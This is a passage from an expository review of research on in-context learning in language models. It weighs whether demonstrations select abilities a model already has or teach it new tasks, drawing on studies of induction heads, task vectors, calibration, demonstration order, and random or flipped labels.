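The results on model size are mixed. With the smallest vocabulary, accuracy was 60% for a 29-million-parameter transformer, 81% for one with 85 million and 85% for one with 115 million. The two larger models were equally good at predicting the training language, so Xie and colleagues suggest that size may improve in-context learning in some way other than better prediction. But the margins of error overlap, and with the largest vocabulary the two models did equally well. An LSTM with only 28 million parameters reached 96%, possibly because LSTMs resemble the process that generated the language. The theory doesn't cover the effect of size, because it assumes a model that has learned its training data perfectly.

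### When the gains should stop

If demonstrations only identify a task, adding more should stop helping once the task is clear. For a familiar task with distinctive examples, that should take only a few demonstrations. GPT-3's results on two-digit addition fit this pattern, as did its results on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. nostalgebraist noted that GPT-3's SuperGLUE score rose with the first demonstration and then stayed nearly flat as more were added.

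On other tasks, GPT-3 kept improving as it received more demonstrations. Its accuracy at removing symbols inserted into a word was more than 20 percentage points higher with 100 demonstrations than with one. Pan and colleagues also found that gains from task learning continued with more demonstrations.

Selecting a task can also be slow when the evidence is weak. If each demonstration were only 1.2 times as likely under the right task, rather than 20 times, the model in the worked example would need about 50 of them to be 99% sure. This might happen with two similar tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive and judging whether it is polite. Weak evidence doesn't explain the symbol puzzle well, because a word full of stray punctuation, followed by the same word without it, leaves little doubt about the task. The improvement after the first example therefore probably reflects something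 more than recognising what to do.

### Selecting from an unlimited menu

The main objection to the Bayesian account is that it can describe learning as easily as selecting. The formula sums over tasks but doesn't limit what counts as a task. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) notes that the hidden variable a model infers could be a writing style or the coefficients of a linear regression. If every possible set of coefficients counts as a task, "selecting the task" means finding the coefficients that fit the examples, which is what most people mean by learning. Ridge regression, which Raventós and colleagues used as their standard for learning, is the Bayesian answer when any coefficients are possible and small ones are more likely.

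One reply is that selecting a known task and learning a new one are two ends of a scale, which measures how much of the answer the prompt has to supply. Choosing one of five equally likely concepts takes a little over two bits of information. Determining the 20 coefficients of one of Garg and colleagues' linear functions takes 20 demonstrations. A request for a French translation may need only a label, while the vocabulary and grammar come from pretraining. On this reply, the elicitation view is that ordinary uses of GPT-3 lie near the selecting end. That claim can be tested, but it is more modest than the claim that the model never learns from demonstrations.

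New combinations are harder to place on the scale. A Stanford AI Lab post describes an experiment by Frieda Rong in which GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to give deliberately wrong labels, such as "animal" for a sport and "sport" for a vegetable. Its training text is unlikely to have taught this scheme. The post suggests that the model may be able to infer the parts of a task separately. GPT-3 already knew how to tell a sport from a vegetable, and its training text would have given it practice in swapping and reordering things. The experiment combined these familiar abilities into a new task.

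This may well be right, but it makes the elicitation view harder to disprove. If the model can combine enough basic operations, almost any rule can be described as one it already knows, including the rules that proponents of the acquisition view cite as examples of learning. An experiment can distinguish the two views only if researchers specify in advance which mappings the model already knows.

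## The case that examples both select and teach

Demonstrations may both select an ability the model already has and teach it something new. On this view, film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative" mostly show the model which familiar task to perform, whereas if the same reviews are labeled "0" or "1", the model must work out from the prompt what the labels mean. One model could do both, in proportions that depend on its size, the task and the number of demonstrations. Testing this requires prompts in which only one of the two processes can help.

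### Random labels and meaningless labels

Pan and colleagues made such prompts by changing the labels in the demonstrations. Task recognition needs only the inputs and the set of labels, not the information about which label goes with which input. A batch of film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" suggest sentiment classification even if the answers are wrong. Task learning depends on the pairing. The researchers compared three versions of each prompt:

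| Version | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | "A great film" → positive | Recognition and learning |
| Random labels | "A great film" → negative | Recognition |
| Abstract labels | "A great film" → 1 | Learning |

The abstract version also left out any wording that described the task. The researchers reassigned the numbers at random for every prompt because "0" turned out to have negative associations.

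The experiments used 16 classification datasets covering sentiment, toxic language, topic or stance, and whether one sentence implies or paraphrases another. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and ten models from Meta's LLaMA and OPT families, the largest with 66 billion.

With eight randomly labelled demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 percentage points and the smallest OPT model by about 5. Larger models and more demonstrations barely improved on this. With abstract labels, more demonstrations barely helped small models but steeply improved the performance of large ones. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well with abstract labels as with correct ones, though the largest LLaMA model did not. Learning also improved more with model size on classifying sentiment than on the harder task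 of judging whether one sentence implies another.

So recognition looks like an old ability, and learning seems to have come with model size. But the abstract labels may require less learning than they appear to. A model that can already tell good reviews from bad only has to learn which number stands for which, and that takes one bit of information when there are two classes. Pan and colleagues concede that matching new labels to old concepts could count as an advanced form of recognition.

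The random labels have the opposite problem. A model that learns from the example pairs will also learn from wrong ones, so larger models might recognise tasks better without scoring higher.

### When a few examples suggest the wrong task

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, offer a theory of how the two processes interact. Like Garg and colleagues, they consider linear functions, but they assume that the functions in the training data fall into groups, each with its own typical coefficients and typical inputs. An ideal predictor responds to demonstrations in two ways. It gives more weight to the groups that fit them, and it shifts each group's coefficients towards those that the demonstrations imply. With two groups and one coefficient, its estimate is:

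```
estimate = p_A × w_A + p_B × w_B
```

Here p is the weight of a group and w is its coefficient. If the functions within each group are very similar, the first few demonstrations change the weights much more than the coefficients, so the predictor mostly selects. After many demonstrations, both coefficients approach the true value, so the weights hardly matter and the predictor has learned the function.

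A few demonstrations can increase the error by selecting the wrong group. Suppose group A has a typical coefficient of 1 and group B of −1, the two start with equal weight, and the true coefficient is −0.5. With no demonstrations, the estimate is 0, an error of 0.5. Now suppose the inputs in the prompt look so much like group A's that a few demonstrations raise its weight to 90%. If the coefficients have not yet moved, the estimate is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, an error of 1.3. The error falls towards zero only with many more demonstrations. Lin and Lee call the initial rise in error "early ascent" and prove that it happens under certain conditions.

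On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3's accuracy fell from 76.2% with no demonstrations to 72.5% with one, then rose to 86.4% with several. These scores cannot show whether GPT-3 selected a wrong task or, as Xie and colleagues would suggest, the prompt's unfamiliar structure interfered. Lin and Lee give a more telling example from GPT-3.5. Their prompt gave the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, followed by "What is the color of banana?" GPT-3.5 answered the second question in Korean, saying that bananas are yellow, instead of translating it.

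They also gave GPT-4 sums whose answers followed an altered rule, which they call biased addition. The table shows how often GPT-4's own answers fitted each rule.

| Demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 25.0% | 63.8% | 66.1% | 50.7% | 20.7% | 14.9% |
| Altered rule | 0% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 39.5% | 75.6% | 83.2% |

One or two demonstrations of an altered addition rule pushed GPT-4 towards ordinary addition, even though the answers shown contradicted it. By the eighth demonstration, GPT-4 mostly followed the altered rule. This is good evidence that the same prompt can first select an old ability and then teach a new one, although GPT-4 may have built the altered rule from operations it already knew.

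The theory also predicts that random labels will eventually hurt performance, because a model that sees enough of them starts to fit them. Lin and Lee found this in several language models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 2, and argue that earlier experiments used too few demonstrations to show it. If they are right, Pan and colleagues' random labels isolate recognition only when the prompt contains few demonstrations. The theory covers an ideally trained predictor on linear tasks, so it is at best a rough guide to language.

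### Copying a pattern

A model can also get the right answer by finding a demonstration that resembles the question and copying its label. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, studied this in eight models with 1.6 to 40 billion parameters. To judge whether a model had recognised a task, they translated its internal activity into words and checked whether a word naming the task, such as "capital", ranked near the top. When a model had not recognised the task, it copied the label of a similar demonstration. If there was none, it tended to repeat the first label in the prompt. This copying takes information from the prompt, but it is a shallow way to learn.

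Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a mechanism that could do the copying. Induction heads, which Gibson and colleagues also found in their small network, copy what followed the current token earlier in the text. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", such a head makes "sat" more likely in two steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token information about the one before it, so "sat" now carries the information that it followed "cat".
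2. When the model reaches the second "cat", the induction head looks for a token that followed "cat", finds "sat" and raises its probability.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. Some induction heads also match by meaning. In a model with 13 billion parameters, the researchers found one that handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple snake: 2". The first word was a month or a colour, the second was an animal or a fruit, and the combination determined the number. At each new line, the head directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type. A model could solve an abstract-label test in much the same way.

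Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. In all their models with more than one layer, the heads formed early in training, just as the models became much better at using context. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced this ability, but the evidence for large models was only correlational.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By this measure, a tiny two-layer model gained about as much from context as the 13-billion-parameter model did. The measure uses ordinary text rather than demonstrations, so this result may not contradict the idea that in-context learning came with size. The larger model also predicted better throughout, and it gained most of its lead within the first ten tokens.

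### A whole task in one vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) found in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that a model can condense a set of demonstrations into a single vector. They gave models prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and recorded a middle layer's activity at the last arrow. They then ran the same model on "Corn →" alone and replaced its activity at the arrow with the recorded vector. If the vector carries the task, the model should answer "Yellow" even though its prompt contains no demonstrations. The first prompt ended with plum instead of corn so that the vector would hold no information about corn.

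They tried this with 18 simple tasks, including translating words and naming capitals, on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The vector preserved about 80–90% of few-shot accuracy, whereas the models reached only 10–20% without the vector or demonstrations. The vector could also override the prompt. When the demonstrations asked for the last item of a list but the inserted vector came from prompts asking for the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. Converting the vector for naming capitals into words produced "capital" and "cities", which had not appeared in the prompt.

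Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to particular attention heads. They gave models demonstrations with shuffled answers, then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct demonstrations. If the right answer became more likely, that head carried information about the task. In GPT-J, they summed the average outputs of the ten most influential of 448 heads to form a function vector.

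On six tasks without demonstrations, adding the function vector raised average accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the largest Llama 2 model. These figures cover only questions that each model could already answer with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of the few-shot ability the vector restores. The vector for antonyms also worked in ordinary sentences. It raised how often GPT-J completed 'The word "x", means' with the opposite of x from 1.5% to 55.2%.

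The vector had little effect when Todd and colleagues added it in a late layer, which suggests that it needs later layers to carry out the task. They conclude that the vector triggers a procedure rather than performing it, and they compare it to a reference to a function in a computer program.

### Which heads carry few-shot performance

Induction heads and function vectors are rival explanations of the same ability. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled heads of each type by replacing their output with an average, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each.

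Disabling the heads that produce function vectors did far more damage than disabling induction heads, especially in larger models. Because some heads do both jobs to some degree, the researchers repeated the test while sparing the strongest heads of the other type. In models above one billion parameters, disabling induction heads then did no more harm than disabling heads at random. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

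Much of the conflict between Yin and Steinhardt's results and those of Olsson and colleagues arises because they measured different things. Disabling induction heads reduced the gain between the 50th and 500th tokens in most of the models, even where it barely affected few-shot accuracy. But most of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks were familiar, such as those Todd and colleagues used, so induction heads may matter more when the mapping is new.

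The two mechanisms are not entirely separate. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but no induction heads had started out as function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that simple copying helps a model develop the more abstract mechanism. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* reports that some of the strongest induction heads also ranked highly for task recognition. Recognition heads attend more to the labels in the demonstrations than other heads do, whereas task-learning heads attend more to the question.

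### What a transferable vector shows

Replacing the whole prompt with one of these vectors shows only that the model represents the task compactly. It doesn't prove that demonstrations only select something already stored, because a new task can be compact too. The coefficients of one of Garg and colleagues' linear functions are only 20 numbers, which would easily fit in a vector. For naming capitals, demonstrations must largely select, since a few examples cannot supply the other capitals, but that was clear from the task itself.

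Gibson and colleagues found a case of this using sequences of ten symbols. They built a simplified version of the recognition circuit, whose only summary of the sequence was a task vector. After training on enough different probability tables, it could also predict sequences from new tables, provided the vector could hold roughly 100 numbers, one for each entry in a table. When trained on only a few tables, it identified stored tables instead, even if the vector was large enough to describe a new one. Successful use of a task vector therefore doesn't show whether the vector points to an old task or describes a new one.

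How models form task vectors is still uncertain. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations. If so, it could carry new information as easily as it could cue something the model learned in training.

Vectors taken from written instructions are better evidence of prior knowledge, because instructions alone give the model no examples to learn from. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) reports that these vectors raised the best models' accuracy without demonstrations from below 20% to above 50%. But instructions and demonstrations shared only a few of their most important attention heads. This suggests that demonstrations affect the model differently from clear instructions, even when it already knows the task.

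A single vector also misses part of what demonstrations do. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* that vectors from Google's Gemma 3 models generally worked better when the prompts they came from contained more demonstrations. On two of 14 simple tasks, counting colours or fruits in a short list, the vectors recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy, although the models themselves improved substantially with more demonstrations. In *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026), one fixed vector per task gave 55.7% accuracy, and a vector that varied with the question gave 75.2%.

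Where a model encodes a task may show whether examples are selecting or teaching it. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) found that, for familiar tasks, a transformer blends the vectors of tasks it knows and settles on the right one as the sequence gets longer. For unfamiliar tasks, it can use a separate set of directions, nearly at right angles to the known vectors, which develops only if the training tasks are varied enough. As evidence built up in the prompt, a language model further trained to follow written instructions showed the same kind of blending.

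## What GPT-2 and the smallest GPT-3 models did with demonstrations

OpenAI researchers were putting demonstrations in prompts a year before GPT-3. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues presented GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and three smaller models of the same design. The results from these models and the smallest GPT-3 models show what few-shot prompting could do at less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size.

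### Few-shot prompting under another name

Radford and colleagues tested translation by giving GPT-2 pairs of English and French sentences joined by an equals sign, then a new sentence followed by another equals sign. GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU translating into French, slightly worse than an earlier method that replaced each word using an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 BLEU translating into English. Even these scores surprised the researchers, who had tried to remove all non-English pages from the training text. They found only about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of text, including phrases that English pages quoted and then translated.

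The researchers also showed GPT-2 a few example questions with answers, then tested it on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. It got 4.1% right. The smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, did no better than the 1.0% scored by always giving the most common answer to each type of question, such as "who" or "where".

Radford and colleagues explained the demonstrations much as the elicitation view would. The sentence pairs were meant to help GPT-2 infer that the task was translation, and the trivia examples were meant to help it infer that answers should be short. But they did not report scores on these tests without demonstrations, so their results don't show how much the demonstrations helped. They did report scores with and without a written cue for summarisation. Adding "TL;DR:" after news articles raised GPT-2's score from 15.0 to 21.4, on a scale that measures overlap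 with reference summaries.

The GPT-2 researchers called all these tests "zero-shot", meaning that the model's weights stayed fixed. In a footnote to the GPT-3 study, Brown and colleagues noted that the term was ambiguous because the method often involved demonstrations, and they used "zero-shot" only for prompts without any. Anyone who applies the later definition to the GPT-2 study will wrongly conclude that few-shot prompting began with GPT-3.

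### The four smallest GPT-3 models

The four smallest GPT-3 models are about the same sizes as the four GPT-2 models. The table gives the scores that Brown and colleagues reported for these GPT-3 models on four tests. In the letter puzzle, the model has to recover a word whose letters have been rotated. In ANLI, it has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and guessing gives about 33%.

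| Test | Demonstrations | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 0 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| | 1 | 1.3 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 26.3 |
| | 64 | 5.0 | 25.5 | 28.5 | 31.1 |
| WebQuestions (% correct) | 0 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| | 1 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 | 9.2 |
| | 64 | 5.5 | 12.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Rotated letters (% correct) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| | 1 | 1.7 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
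| | 100 | 4.6 | 9.3 | 10.7 | 14.5 |
| ANLI, third round (% correct) | 0 | 33.6 | 34.0 | 33.8 | 33.4 |
| | 1 | 35.0 | 32.6 | 33.0 | 33.9 |
| | 50 | 35.0 | 34.4 | 35.1 | 36.0 |

The 350-million-parameter model could barely translate French without demonstrations, but with 64 it scored 25.5, more than the full GPT-3 scored with none. Part of the gain from the first demonstration may come from the prompt format, which changed from a question to an equals sign. The format was the same for one and 64 demonstrations, so the rise from 15.9 with one to 25.5 with 64 is better evidence that the model was using the demonstrations.

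This model also scored more than twice as high as GPT-2, which had four times as many parameters. The two studies generated translations in different ways, so the scores are not strictly comparable. The smaller model probably did better mainly because it was trained on more French, as about 7% of the words in GPT-3's training text were in languages other than English. GPT-2's poor translations are therefore weak evidence of how well a model of its size could use demonstrations.

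On WebQuestions, demonstrations raised the same model's accuracy almost fourfold, though it still got seven out of eight questions wrong. The letter puzzle matters more for the acquisition view because it is one of the tasks that Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3 learned from the prompt. With demonstrations, the 1.3-billion-parameter model went from no correct answers to 14.5%. If GPT-3 was learning the puzzle, much smaller models were learning it too, though less well.

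Demonstrations sometimes made small models worse. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, GPT-2 often gave a sensible next word that could not end the sentence. Barring such words raised its accuracy from 52.7% to 63.2%. Brown and colleagues tried to convey the same constraint with fill-in-the-blank demonstrations. These lowered the 125-million-parameter GPT-3's accuracy from 42.7% to 22.0%, and 15 of them lowered the 350-million-parameter model's from 54.3% to 40.4%. The small models evidently handled the new format less well than ordinary text.

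Some figures for the 125-million-parameter model may be unreliable. On more than 20 tests, including LAMBADA and ANLI, its scores with one demonstration and with many are identical. This is very unlikely to be chance, so one set of results may have been entered twice. The results for translation, WebQuestions and the letter puzzle do not have this problem.

### Correcting a bias towards certain answers

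A model may be able to tell good reviews from bad ones and still call nearly all of them good. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) that GPT-3 favoured answers that were common in the prompt, answers near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training text. With one sentiment prompt, calling a review positive whenever GPT-3 gave that answer a probability above the usual 50% produced many false positives, but raising the cut-off to 68% would have made it right 94% of the time.

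Their remedy, called contextual calibration, measures the bias by giving the model an input with no content:

1. Put "N/A" where the test review would go, and record the probability of each answer. In one example, GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%, leaving 38.2% for "negative".
2. For a real review, divide each answer's probability by the probability it had for "N/A".
3. Choose the answer with the larger result.

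Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 61.8% with no review and 58% with a real one. Dividing each label's probability with the review by its probability without one gives 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for "positive" and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for "negative". The review made "positive" less likely, so the corrected answer is "negative". The method needs no further labelled examples and leaves the weights unchanged, so it is a form of elicitation.

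Zhao and colleagues also tried it on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. The table gives its accuracy, averaged over different sets of demonstrations.

| Test | Demonstrations | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0 | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| | 4 | 64.9% | 73.8% |
| Topic of an article (14 classes) | 0 | 64.3% | 58.3% |
| | 1 | 33.6% | 69.5% |
| | 4 | 53.0% | 75.3% |
| Departure day in a flight request | 0 | 1.0% | 2.5% |
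| | 1 | 62.3% | 68.7% |
| | 4 | 81.1% | 83.2% |

On film reviews, GPT-2 did best with the correction and no demonstrations. It could already judge sentiment fairly well, but its uncorrected score understated this ability. On article topics, demonstrations seemed to lower accuracy before the correction, but with it, four demonstrations raised accuracy by 17 points. The drop with a single demonstration probably has the same cause the researchers found in GPT-3, which tended to repeat the one answer it had been shown.

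The flight requests are the clearest case of a small model using demonstrations well, even without the correction. A typical request is for flights leaving Oakland on Tuesday and arriving in Philadelphia on Wednesday, and the model has to answer "tuesday". The task requires only a knowledge of ordinary English, but the model must pick the right day and write nothing else. One demonstration shows both requirements, and it raised GPT-2's accuracy from 1% to 62%. The low score without demonstrations may be due more to the scoring, which required an exact match, than to a failure to understand the request.

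Calibration does not always help. On CB, another test of whether one statement follows from another, it lowered GPT-2's accuracy from 44.6% to 17.9% when the prompt had no demonstrations. It also assumes that a model should give every answer equal probability when the input has no content, which suits tests where the answers are equally common but may not suit others.

### The same demonstrations in a different order

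The order of the demonstrations can matter as much as their content. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model classified reviews with 88.5% accuracy when the prompt showed a negative review followed by a positive one. When they swapped the two reviews, accuracy fell to 51.3%, about the same as guessing.

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) examined how the order of demonstrations affected all four sizes of GPT-2. Four demonstrations can be arranged in 24 orders. The largest GPT-2 classified over 90% of film reviews correctly with some orders, close to the accuracy of models trained on more than 60,000 labelled examples, but was near chance with others.

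The researchers then looked for a way to find good orders without labelled test data. They noticed that in most bad orders the model gave nearly the same answer to everything. So they had the model write new reviews, ignored the labels it attached to them, and had it classify these reviews using each order. They kept the four orders that gave the most even spread of answers, as measured by entropy:

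```
entropy = −[ p(positive) × ln p(positive) + p(negative) × ln p(negative) ]
```

An order scores 0.69, the maximum, if it leads the model to call half the reviews positive, and 0.33 if it leads the model to call 90% of them positive. The table compares the average accuracy of all 24 orders with that of the four chosen this way. The last column shows the four orders that did best on the labelled test data, which is an upper limit rather than a fair few-shot score.

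| GPT-2 model | All orders | Chosen without labels | Best orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1B | 58.9% | 63.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.3B | 61.0% | 78.7% | 85.5% |
| 0.8B | 74.5% | 84.8% | 88.9% |
| 1.5B | 66.8% | 81.8% | 86.1% |

Every order contains the same four labelled reviews, so a better order gives the model no extra examples to learn from. The improvement from 61.0% to 78.7% therefore shows that the second-smallest GPT-2 could do much more with four demonstrations than its accuracy with an average prompt suggested. The improvement does not show whether the model was learning from the demonstrations or only recognising the task.

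Like calibration, this method favours a balanced set of answers, and the film reviews were balanced. On a test that sorts questions into six unequal classes, the method lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 49.2% to 46.1%. Good orders also differ from model to model. One order gave 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 but 51.6% on the next size down, so comparing models with a single fixed order can make either look worse than it is. *Order Matters* (2025), a later study of the same problem, also found it difficult to identify orders that work well in general.

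### Models trained on much less text

Small models trained on little text show fainter signs of the same behaviour. In *GPT or BERT*, Charpentier and Samuel (2024) trained models with 119 million parameters for the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that limits training text to an amount closer to what a child might encounter. Their limit was 100 million words, though they repeated the text many times during training. Some models learned only to continue text, as GPT models do, others learned only to fill in hidden words, as masked language models do, and the rest were hybrids that learned both.

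With 20 demonstrations, the hybrids classified 52.3% to 57.5% of film reviews correctly. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 51.8%, and models trained in only one of the two ways scored below that. Charpentier and Samuel describe the result as "some signs of in-context learning", which seems about right. Without a zero-shot score for comparison, it is unclear how much the demonstrations helped. Still, the best hybrid came close to the 58.9% that the smallest GPT-2 averaged with four demonstrations.

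In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, then disabled the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer. This reduced few-shot performance more than disabling the same number of random heads, so even models this small seem to use the copying mechanism that Olsson and colleagues described. They still performed poorly, with average few-shot scores across 14 standard benchmarks of 22.7 for the smallest model and only 24.2 for the largest.

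### Where demonstrations did not help

On tasks that require comparing two sentences, small models did little better than guessing, whatever the prompt. All the GPT-3 models below 175 billion parameters scored close to 33% on ANLI, about the rate expected from guessing, even with 50 demonstrations. On RTE, a simpler test of whether one sentence implies another, GPT-2 models scored at most 58.2% even with their best four orderings of the demonstrations, compared with 52.7% for always giving the more common answer. Lu and colleagues suggest that no good prompt may exist for models of this size.

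A large few-shot advantage can hide this kind of failure. WiC tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Without demonstrations, all eight GPT-3 models scored exactly zero, which is far worse than guessing and must come from the prompt format or the scoring. With one demonstration, they all scored about 50%, or chance. On CB, one demonstration raised the smallest model's score from zero to 55.4%, only slightly above the 51.8% it would get by always giving the most common answer. These two tests account for almost all of its apparent gain on the SuperGLUE collection, where one demonstration raised its average from 40.6 to 54.4.

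Arithmetic was nearly as bad. After 50 solved problems, the 1.3-billion-parameter model got 4.5% of two-digit additions right and 0.6% of three-digit ones.

*Agentic Large Language Models* puts the boundary at around 100 billion parameters, and these failures partly explain why. On ANLI, only the largest GPT-3 model did noticeably better than chance. But that boundary is wrong by a factor of several hundred for translation, where demonstrations made a large difference at 350 million parameters and a small one at 125 million. Models of a few hundred million parameters could use demonstrations, though often unreliably, to recall a stored fact or copy the right word from a sentence, but not to do arithmetic or judge whether one sentence follows from another.

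## What happens when the examples are wrong or the task is new

A good score with ordinary demonstrations does not show that a model learned from them, because a model that could already do the task would give the same answers. Wrong demonstrations are more informative because they should cause errors in a model that learns from them but have little effect on one that only needs to recognise the task. Tasks that cannot have appeared in the training text are also informative, since the model has no stored ability for the demonstrations to select.

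### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the labels in the demonstrations with random ones. They tested models ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Most models still did much better than without demonstrations.

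The paper's 12 models are six models, each used in two ways. The direct method compares how probable each label is given the review, while the channel method compares how probable the review is given each label.

If there are two classes, about half of random labels will be right by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-J kept 97% of its gain from demonstrations. On classification its performance fell by nearly 10%, though it still did better than with no demonstrations.

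The researchers then changed other parts of the demonstrations, using GPT-J and MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 with extra training in using demonstrations.

| Change to the demonstrations | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Unrelated sentences in place of the inputs | 3 to 16 points lower in three of the four set-ups |
| Random English words in place of the labels | 5 to 16 points lower with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |
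| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | Close to having no demonstrations, or worse |

The elicitation view easily explains these results, because on that view the model can already match inputs to answers before it is given any examples. Xie and colleagues' earlier theory also allowed for some benefit from examples with random answers.

Min and colleagues wrote that their results suggest language models do not learn new tasks from a prompt if learning means picking up the pairing of inputs and labels, but that they do if learning includes adapting to the format and the range of answers. They also made the testable claim that few-shot prompting may fail on any task whose pairing the model does not already have.

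### What the average hid

Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that an average over many datasets conceals large differences between them. They varied the percentage of correct labels in the prompt and fitted a straight line to the results:

```
accuracy = a + b × (percentage of correct labels)
```

The slope b is how many points of accuracy the model loses for each percentage point of labels made wrong. It averaged about 0.31 across 17 classification datasets in this set-up, so going from all correct to all wrong labels would lower accuracy by about 31 points. On some datasets the slope was slightly negative. On a hate-speech dataset it reached 0.815, and GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between correct and wholly incorrect labels.

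Part of the disagreement comes from method. Yoo and colleagues found that models are less sensitive to wrong labels under the channel method, which Min and colleagues used for their most prominent results. Task difficulty matters more than method. Where the slope was below 0.1, the model was struggling to do the task at all. Min and colleagues also noted that, with the direct method instead of the channel method, several of their models did no better than guessing on many datasets even when the labels were correct. A model that is guessing has no accuracy above chance to lose, so those cases are not evidence that labels don't matter.

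The 80-point difference probably overstates the effect. The classes in the hate-speech dataset are unequal in size, so making every label wrong also changes which label is most common in the prompt, and models tend to favour common labels. When Yoo and colleagues balanced the labels on datasets of this kind, the average slope was still substantial, at 0.19 for GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) and 0.31 for GPT-J.

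Accuracy can also miss the effect of wrong labels. If they lower the probability that a model gives the right answer from 95% to 57%, the answer still counts as correct. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore measured the probabilities, using every number of demonstrations from zero to the most that would fit in the prompt. They tested models from the LLaMA and Falcon families on nine tasks. When a model could do a task with correct labels, random labels almost always made its predictions worse.

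This was true on all nine tasks for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. On film reviews, its average log probability for the right answer was 0.51 lower with random labels, which corresponds to a probability about 40% lower. The drop also grew with the number of demonstrations, as Lin and Lee's theory predicts.

Much less of the original finding therefore holds up than its fame suggests. Demonstrations with random labels often help, so anyone who holds the acquisition view must accept that some of the benefit doesn't come from learning how inputs are paired with labels. But models do use the pairing, which is unexpected on a strict elicitation view.

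### Labels that contradict what the model knows

A harder test flips every label, so the demonstrations call good reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive". The researchers still score the answers by the ordinary meaning of the labels. A model that is normally right 90% of the time would score 10% if it followed the flipped labels by reversing every answer. A score of 50% would mean the model had stopped relying on its old knowledge without adopting the new rule.

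In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 demonstrations per class. Flipping the labels in these demonstrations cut the average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 90.3% to 22.5%. A model that fully followed the flipped labels would have scored 9.7%. Google's PaLM models, which have up to 540 billion parameters, fell as low as 31%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and their accuracy often stayed above 50%. The researchers concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges with model size.

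GPT-3 does not fit that conclusion well. Even its 175-billion-parameter version fell only to about 50%, so on this test it did not show the ability that the acquisition view attributes to it. Wei and colleagues grouped it with the small models because it behaved like them, which makes the claim about size partly circular. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002, and that model's training differed from GPT-3's in ways the researchers could not determine. The three PaLM models are better evidence because they differ only in size.

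Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with unrelated words, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive. Performance fell much less in larger models than in smaller ones, as in Pan and colleagues' experiments. When judging whether one sentence implies another, PaLM performed at chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters but well above chance with 540 billion. Even small models beat chance on easier tasks, including classifying film reviews.

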